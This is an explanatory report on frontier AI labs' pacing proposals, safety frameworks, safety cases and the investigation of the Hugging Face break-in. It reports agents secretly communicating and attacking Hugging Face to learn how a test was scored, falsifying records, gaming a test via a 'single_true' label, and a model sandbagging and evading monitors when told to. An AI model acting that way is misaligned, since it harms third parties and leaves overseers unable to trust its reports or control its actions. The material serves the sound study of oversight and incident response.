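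In September Amodei proposed first putting independent evaluators inside every frontier lab, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He said he made the change because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. In his November essay he outlined US legislation that would regulate the pace of development.

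That essay appeared on 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The most detailed plan is a draft international agreement from a year earlier, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

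| Proposal | Trigger | Verification | Enforcer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None named | Tools still to be developed | None named | Nobody has to slow down, and Chinese labs may not join |
| Anthropic's plan, from Amodei | A significantly more capable model, or unacceptable risk | Evaluators inside labs, tests and audits | Anthropic for its own promises; a government agency under the proposed law | The delays are short and do not bind China |
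| Altman and Brockman's plan, from OpenAI | Capability thresholds, with no first one set | Perplexity as a shared measure, with no checker named | None named | A lab cannot break a limit that nobody has set |
| Draft agreement, from Scher and colleagues | Any training run above a fixed size, once the agreement is in force | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | A council led by the United States and China, using sanctions and other pressure | Governments lack the political will, and the halt would be costly |

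The petition is the easiest to support because it commits nobody to slowing down. It resembles the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher recommend building before anyone decides to use it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to show people across the industry that others also saw a possible need for coordination. That has some value in a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the others to. But Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the government.

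### Choosing a limit

Anthropic has made the most concrete promise. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. A waiting period is more specific than a promise to be careful because an evaluator can check when it starts and ends.

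Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would gain. If labs applied the longer waiting period to every improvement from January 2027, the median delay to fully automated AI research would be about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work would be delayed by three and a half to five months. Applying the 14-day period throughout would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland acknowledges that these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a waiting period delays the first milestone by roughly the length of the period and the second by up to about twice that.

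Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lifland's model estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so training can start with better methods. The postponement may still be worthwhile for the security improvements.

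*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström wants the driver to stop, and if he is right about the danger, 14 days is plainly inadequate. Lifland also wants much more, but sees some value in a lab practising a technique it may later need to use for longer.

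OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, is a score for how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

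A shared measure would help, since labs can't agree on a limit without one. But a lab might stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking or long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is a fair description until somebody sets a numerical limit, although a limit that rises only after a lab demonstrates better safeguards could still slow that lab down.

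The draft agreement limits training runs by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is about a quarter of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP or so used to train DeepSeek-R1, though existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing. A fixed limit therefore becomes less strict each year, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

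### Checking and enforcing it

Frontier training is fairly easy to check because it needs thousands of expensive chips from very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip carried out 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and about two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for a ban. Someone could therefore secretly complete a run that should have been monitored, but a banned run would take years.

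Research is much harder to check. An idea for a better algorithm can be written in a notebook, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Amodei's evaluators could help here, because they would have roughly the same access as employees and would see how a lab trains its models as well as the finished products. But they can only inspect labs that admit them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the US government to require the same of other frontier companies.

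Enforcement is even harder for companies to arrange among themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. Even if Amodei's motives are good, a rival that suspects a trick won't slow down, so the leading company is badly placed to set the rules.

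Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals can agree. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects the government's decisions to be disputed, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably.

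The day after Amodei's September essay, American companies seemed to broadly agree with the idea. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had already disagreed. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had taken up the idea, so nobody with the power to punish a company for racing had agreed to do so.

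### Chinese and open-weight developers

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If a single American lab paused, rivals would probably catch up even sooner, since other American labs are closer behind.

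Six months could be long enough to secure a lab's weights or patch important software, but Lifland thinks that reducing the risk from superintelligence to a very low level would take many years, longer than any American lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants American labs to slow down within the lead they have.

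Amodei would also keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with it. The restrictions protect the American lead and therefore the time available for safety work. But they may convince Chinese officials that a slowdown is another way to keep China behind. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline would be useful, but it is much easier to agree on than inspectors in data centres.

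The fear of China partly rests on the assumption that *W*, the winner's advantage, is large. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in models would turn into military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If Bauschard is right, both countries have less to lose from a joint pause than their leaders may think. In Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost of catastrophe at which a joint pause becomes stable.

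Open-weight models cause a different problem, because no waiting period or inspection can recall them and people can improve them with far less computing power than it took to train them. Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, though his company says it has never advocated banning open weights, as Willison recounts. Followers who distil the leaders' models may slow down somewhat when the leaders do, because they have less to copy. A lab gets this benefit only if it also delays public access, since rivals can copy a model that is on public sale while the lab's own researchers wait.

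Anthropic and OpenAI could make a smaller agreement with each other before solving all this, if the government confirms that it is legal. Each could promise to match the other's waiting period for up to 90 days, accept checks by the same outside evaluators, and keep the right to resume if the other breaks the deal or a named rival catches up. OpenAI has already paused some of its work alone, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", and a matching promise from Anthropic would reduce the competitive disadvantage of the next pause.

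## Setting the conditions for further training and release

A lab that promises to slow down when a model becomes too dangerous has to define "too dangerous" beforehand. Otherwise its leaders will decide when the model is finished and customers are waiting, and almost any reason to go ahead will sound good. Labs write these conditions into their safety frameworks.

### Writing a rule that can stop a lab

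The makers of Heron, the hypothetical model discussed earlier, feared it would learn to break into networks without human help. A rule for Heron has to cover six points.

1. The harm. "Misuse" is too vague to test for. "An unskilled attacker shuts down a regional power grid" tells staff which abilities matter.
2. The threshold. The lab describes what Heron would have to do to make that harm much more likely, such as breaking into well-defended industrial systems on its own.
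3. The test. Experts set Heron to work on copies of real control systems with its safeguards off. The lab fixes the worrying score in advance, and sets it low, because attackers will have more time than testers.
4. The safeguard. The lab lists what must be in place before it continues training, before staff use Heron and before the public does.
5. The decision-maker. The rule names who can stop the work and who, if anyone, can overrule that person.
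6. Unclear evidence. If the tests don't settle the matter by a set date, the lab acts as if Heron had crossed the threshold.

Choosing a test is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that OpenAI delayed that August, describes a quiz on the practical knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a warning sign. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raises its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a precaution, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. In another test, which OpenAI is retiring, some versions of the model worked out how many correct answers each question had from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

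With tests like these, the sixth point will often determine what happens. Poor tests lead to a release if staff must prove that a model is dangerous before anyone stops, and to a delay if they must prove that it is safe.

### What three companies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would extend the framework. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

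| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Catastrophe through misuse, or through AI that works against its developers | Severe harm through misuse, automated AI research or loss of control |
| Threshold | High and Critical levels in three areas | Descriptions of dangerous abilities | Critical capability levels in each area |
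| Test | Automated tests and attempts by experts | Evaluations that feed into published risk reports | Early-warning evaluations |
| Safeguard | Listed for High, but not for Critical | A plan for Anthropic alone, and a stricter recommendation for the industry | Security for the weights, and a safety case before release |
| Who decides | Executives, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
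| Unclear evidence | Has applied the stricter level when it could not rule it out | Did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025; now argues the point in its risk reports | Sets off an alert before a model reaches the level |

OpenAI's rules are the most explicit about when to halt. Anthropic's now depend more on whether its leaders find a written argument about risk convincing. That suits cases nobody foresaw, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its own policy.

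### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets levels only for abilities that meet five criteria, and three areas qualify. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, it must be measurable, and the harm must be on the scale in the table above. Older tools must be unable to cause the harm in the same way, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

| Area | High | Critical | Astra's level |
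|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | High |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical |
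| AI self-improvement | Matches giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in about four weeks | Below High |

At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model's weights. For the first two areas, it must also have safeguards against misuse before public release, and for cybersecurity it needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use by staff. At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done when it wrote the rule.

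An ability that doesn't qualify for a level gets much weaker treatment. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had levels for "model autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI kept levels for self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics, for which it sets only "potential responses". Long-range autonomy includes carrying out a long cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it did not yet understand the danger well enough to measure it. A year later its agents carried out something close to such an attack at Hugging Face. An ability that a lab can't measure well may be the one that needs a precautionary rule.

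### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The company restricted Astra's network access, encrypted its weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

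In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. This is a good example of a rule for unclear evidence, because nobody has to win an argument to stop the work when there is doubt.

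OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its experts had asked Astra, without giving it hints, to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections and combine them into a working attack. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

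Outside testers had more mixed results. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. One browser and one operating system are arguably not many, so OpenAI could have defended a lower classification. It deserves credit for choosing the stricter reading to its own disadvantage.

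In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for Sol. Other filters would have to catch the rest. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the systems around a hard task instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring for customers that can stop a task partway through. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would at first get Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

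OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a problem with one of the main safeguards. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and sometimes its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI replied that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules when nobody told it to. That is relevant, but it means relying more on the model to behave well when misbehaviour is becoming harder to detect. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not show the model is reliable in every setting.

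### A threshold that set a price

The Critical level still allowed Astra's release but made it later, more expensive, and less useful to customers who wanted the hacking abilities.

The instruction to halt had little chance of doing more than that. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level but had not yet confirmed it, the company paused work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest under stricter controls. Its two-week pause in some training was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, not to this finding. By the time OpenAI officially classified Astra as Critical, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so it never publicly held that Astra was Critical and lacked adequate safeguards.

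Conditions on training and release can still protect people. If they are strict enough, a lab will abandon some models or leave out some abilities, and the delay gives it time to find faults. A ban on every model with dangerous abilities would also forbid one that a lab had made safe to use. But OpenAI set the conditions for Astra after it had built the model, and it alone judged whether it had met them. It required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and nobody outside the company can check whether a risk is sufficiently small without a number to compare it with.

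OpenAI could make it harder to compromise on its next decision by publishing the standard first. For example, it could promise not to release a model while skilled testers can use the public version, with all its safeguards on, to produce a working attack on a hardened system within 200 hours. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the model was safe, because criminals might later find a method that the testers missed. But failing it would prevent the release, whatever the executives thought of the remaining risk.

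### The clause on rivals

A lab can also relax its framework's rules long before they apply to a model. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a section on "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

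OpenAI reasons that a rival's model raises the danger whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can download a model that explains how to culture a pathogen, a filter that blocks the same explanation in ChatGPT prevents much less harm but still blocks some honest biologists.

This reasoning can weaken safeguards across the industry when several companies use it. Suppose one lab's filters stop 80% of dangerous requests, and three others stop 99%. Each of the three can drop to 85% and truthfully say that it is still more careful than the worst. Each can also say that its own change added little risk, yet an attacker now has four weak filters to choose from. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. The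 February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework included a similar condition, that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The requirement to announce any change is the best part of OpenAI's clause, because it lets critics dispute the comparison. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI defended the release by citing the strength of the safeguards and did not rely on the clause.

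### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it withdrew its original commitment to pause if its protections weren't ready for the next capability level, regardless of what its rivals did. It now says it will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides the argument that less careful rivals would set the pace. The thresholds were blurrier than the company had expected, because its tests could often show that a model might be dangerous but not that it was. One company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. Governments had also done much less to regulate AI than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first version.

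Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that the change showed safety methods were failing to keep up with what models could do. Painter also worried that, with no fixed threshold, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Another weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it meets the new condition of leading the race. The condition also commits a lab to nothing when it is level with its rivals, which is when competitive pressure is strongest.

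Anthropic can fairly answer that it would have been worse to keep a promise on paper and break it later. People who rely on a promise need to know if a company no longer means to keep it. But blurry thresholds are a poor reason to drop the commitment to pause. A lab that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold could assume that it has, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's case rests mostly on the argument about rivals, which doesn't rule out short pauses. Anthropic seems to have accepted some of this by November, when it promised a 14-day waiting period. That promise is much smaller than the old one, but it doesn't depend on which lab is ahead.

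### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, published a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%.

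| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the largest gap, and it should be the easiest to close, because a company can copy a rule about who makes decisions without waiting for a scientific discovery. In risk analysis, however, even the best answers combined reach only 39%, so much of the problem may be that nobody knows how to do it yet.

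Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. On the danger of people losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Frameworks also tended to say that a company "may consider" a pause, without making clear who would decide. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions. Without a published explanation of each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards.

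These scores measure documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was a good one, and they acknowledge that the scoring required judgement. Anthropic's score also predates its February revision. Still, a company that won't say in advance what would make it stop gives the public little to hold it to. California law may even encourage vague commitments, such as a promise to "consider" something, which are hard to break, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

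### Safety cases

Labs can use thresholds to decide when to worry, but they also need a way to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. A safety case is meant to show this through a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers borrow the method from aviation and nuclear power. It also recommended that governments encourage the practice and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a similar proposal but acknowledged open questions about how to write a safety case.

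Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for frontier AI usually make one of three arguments: the model is unable to cause a given harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to try. As models improve, developers lose the first argument, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking. They must then rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, which are harder to demonstrate.

How a model will be used matters as much as the model itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which re-examines the foundations of AI safety cases, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context". An argument that a model is safe for 200 monitored engineers therefore does little to show that it is safe for millions of customers.

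On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training itself. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in detail. A team that wants to start or continue a reinforcement learning run has to explain how it is training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. Another employee then looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the team has to reply. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

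The individual veto is a big improvement on a vote, because one worried reviewer can block approval. But all the reviewers work for the company, and each will know the downsides of a veto. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors.

By November the company had extended the idea beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Without the first review, staff could use a dangerous model for months before anyone had to justify that use.

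### A short safety case with a weak link

Suppose the lab wants to let 200 engineers use Heron to write code for three months. The team makes this argument:

1. Heron rarely tries to do anything harmful that nobody asked for. It never did so in 30,000 realistic test tasks, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.
2. The engineers will give Heron 50,000 tasks, so there should be at most about 5 harmful attempts.
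3. The monitor misses 2% of attempts. Testers planted 500, and it caught 490.
4. There should therefore be at most about 0.1 unnoticed attempts in three months.
5. Heron has no internet access and can't change the lab's public products, so the damage from one unnoticed attempt would probably be small.
6. The lab can accept this risk.

The third step is the weakest. The employee who writes the dissent report finds that all 500 planted attempts came from an older model, which wrote out its plans in full before acting. The monitor caught that model largely by reading those plans. The dissenter asks testers to instruct Heron to hide what it is doing, and the monitor then misses half the attempts. The estimate of unnoticed attempts rises from 0.1 to 2.5.

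Nothing else in the argument has changed, and a reviewer who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to object. The team could reply that Heron hid its plans only because testers told it to, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the first step already accounts for how rarely Heron misbehaves. The monitor matters only when Heron does, and a model that is breaking the rules may well try to hide it.

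The reviewers could veto the plan or change it. If the engineers give Heron only 2,000 tasks, there should be at most about 0.2 harmful attempts and 0.1 unnoticed ones, which is the risk the team originally asked the lab to accept. Heron can start on those tasks while engineers build a monitor that doesn't depend on what Heron writes down.

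## Finding out what failed after an incident

A lab can meet all its own conditions and still have an incident. It then has to find out which software failed and which decisions allowed the incident. If it repairs only the software, it may make the same decisions again.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was scored. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

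### Seven steps, in order

1. Contain the harm. The lab stops every run that uses the model, cuts its connections and locks up its weights. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert that led it to the agents. But OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family. An up-to-date list of which models are running, and where, would make this faster.
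2. Preserve the records. Staff copy logs, internal messages and model versions to a place that neither the model nor the people under review can alter. This has to happen before repairs, which can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised system in early July, the rebuild wiped the agents' messages from it, though staff had kept a copy of the storage.
3. Tell those affected, without waiting to learn the cause. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation, which helped both companies realise that they were looking at the same attack.
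4. Appoint an investigator who does not report to the people under review. A committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's inquiry, and the security company CrowdStrike helped to check the findings. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI wrote the report.
5. Establish the chain of decisions. The investigator lists each point at which someone could have stopped the incident, what that person knew and what they chose, including any choice to do nothing. People should give their accounts before they read anyone else's.
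6. Publish the findings, what remains unknown and who had the right to edit the text. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, whereas METR later found that they mostly wanted to understand the scoring. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, which is a reasonable way to publish early.
7. Assign repairs with dates. Each repair needs a named owner, a deadline and a test of whether it works. OpenAI's plan of action contains a long list of changes, but no named owner or deadline for any of them.

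Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to publish more. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency", including details of the attack that the rest of the industry could study, and for $100 million worth of computing to build defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the published accounts and describes Hugging Face's report as more technical than OpenAI's. Hugging Face's report contains code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's is almost all text and leaves out the instructions that researchers gave the agents.

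### Five questions for classifying the failure

Once the investigator has the chain of decisions, five questions help to show what kind of failure it was and what would repair it.

| Question | What to repair if the answer is bad |
|---|---|
| Was there a rule for this situation? | Write one, and say which runs and models it covers |
| Did people follow it? | Find out why not, then make it easier to follow or harder to bypass |
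| Did the warning reach someone with authority? | Change who receives reports, and set triggers that staff can't overlook |
| Could that person act? | Give them the power, the information and a working way to stop the run |
| What did acting cost them? | Protect people who stop work in good faith, and make stopping the default when there is doubt |

If all five answers are good, the failure was probably technical, but usually more than one answer is bad. An investigator should ask the questions separately for each warning, since a company may handle some warnings better than others.

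### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's report and the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe several occasions when staff could have learned what was happening.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
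| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to a serious compromise of an internal system | They took the system offline and closed the routes they had found; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
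| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The rules barred agents from having open internet access or communicating across separate tasks, but the rules for staff were less complete. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it only began adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, with triggers for escalation, after the incident. In May, staff may therefore not have had clear instructions about whom to tell.

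OpenAI also had no rule requiring monitors on every run in which a model used tools. It monitored models' written reasoning in many large training runs and in most internal coding, but it admits that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It now requires them for all training and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is probably a better guide to how they would handle a repeat of this attack than an unexpected one.

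OpenAI has not published the rules that applied to its staff, so it is hard to say whether they followed them. Staff investigated the alert on 27 June and found its source. They may have been reassured that it came from a hacking test, which can be expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking. But the test was supposed to stay inside its boundaries, and they had evidence that it hadn't.

The clearest failure was that warnings did not reach the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. They did not know the message board existed, although one team had seen such activity in May and responders had identified it again only a week before the outage. Because some people at the company had understood the traffic, a better reporting line looks more useful than it would if nobody had.

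People at OpenAI were able to act by July at the latest, when they took the compromised system offline. It is unclear whether the on-call staff in June had the authority to stop the run themselves. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it is building tools to halt many tests at once. This suggests that responders lacked both clear authority and a fast enough way to halt the tests.

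The published accounts don't show what consequences the responders would have faced for acting. A responder might well hesitate to stop a test, because the lost time is obvious to everyone even if stopping prevented an attack that nobody will ever see. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI later adopted for serious alerts makes stopping easier, because someone who stops a run is then following instructions.

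The decision to resume testing on 7 July may have mattered more than the advice of 27 June. Stopping the June run would not by itself have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from runs that began on or after 7 July. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day. Before testing resumed, someone should have had to explain how the agents had behaved in May and June, as well as which flaws engineers had fixed.

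OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. How a lab classifies an incident affects who investigates it. Security staff will look for the vulnerability, while alignment researchers will also ask why the model was looking for one.

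### What the two inquiries could not establish

OpenAI investigated the whole sequence from the spring to late July, including its own response. METR's investigation was much narrower. Two of its staff and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, almost all from 7 to 13 July. They answered seven agreed questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. One question, which OpenAI had asked for, was whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour.

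The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs from METR's review, so METR's findings neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's account of its oversight. METR does report that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It does not say whether the researchers knew this at the time or worked it out after the attack.

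METR was open about its limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not its substantive conclusions.

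The evidence was difficult to use. Nobody could read all the records in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it would have been less likely to notice better-disguised ones. METR also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. That was sensible containment, but a lab could allow supervised access in a sealed environment so that investigators can test how the model behaves when conditions change.

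Between them, the inquiries left the most important questions about oversight unanswered:

- whom the team told in late May, if anyone, and why the warning went no further
- who gave the advice on 27 June, for what reason, and whether that person could have stopped the run
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and what they knew
- whether pressure to finish the tests influenced any of these decisions.

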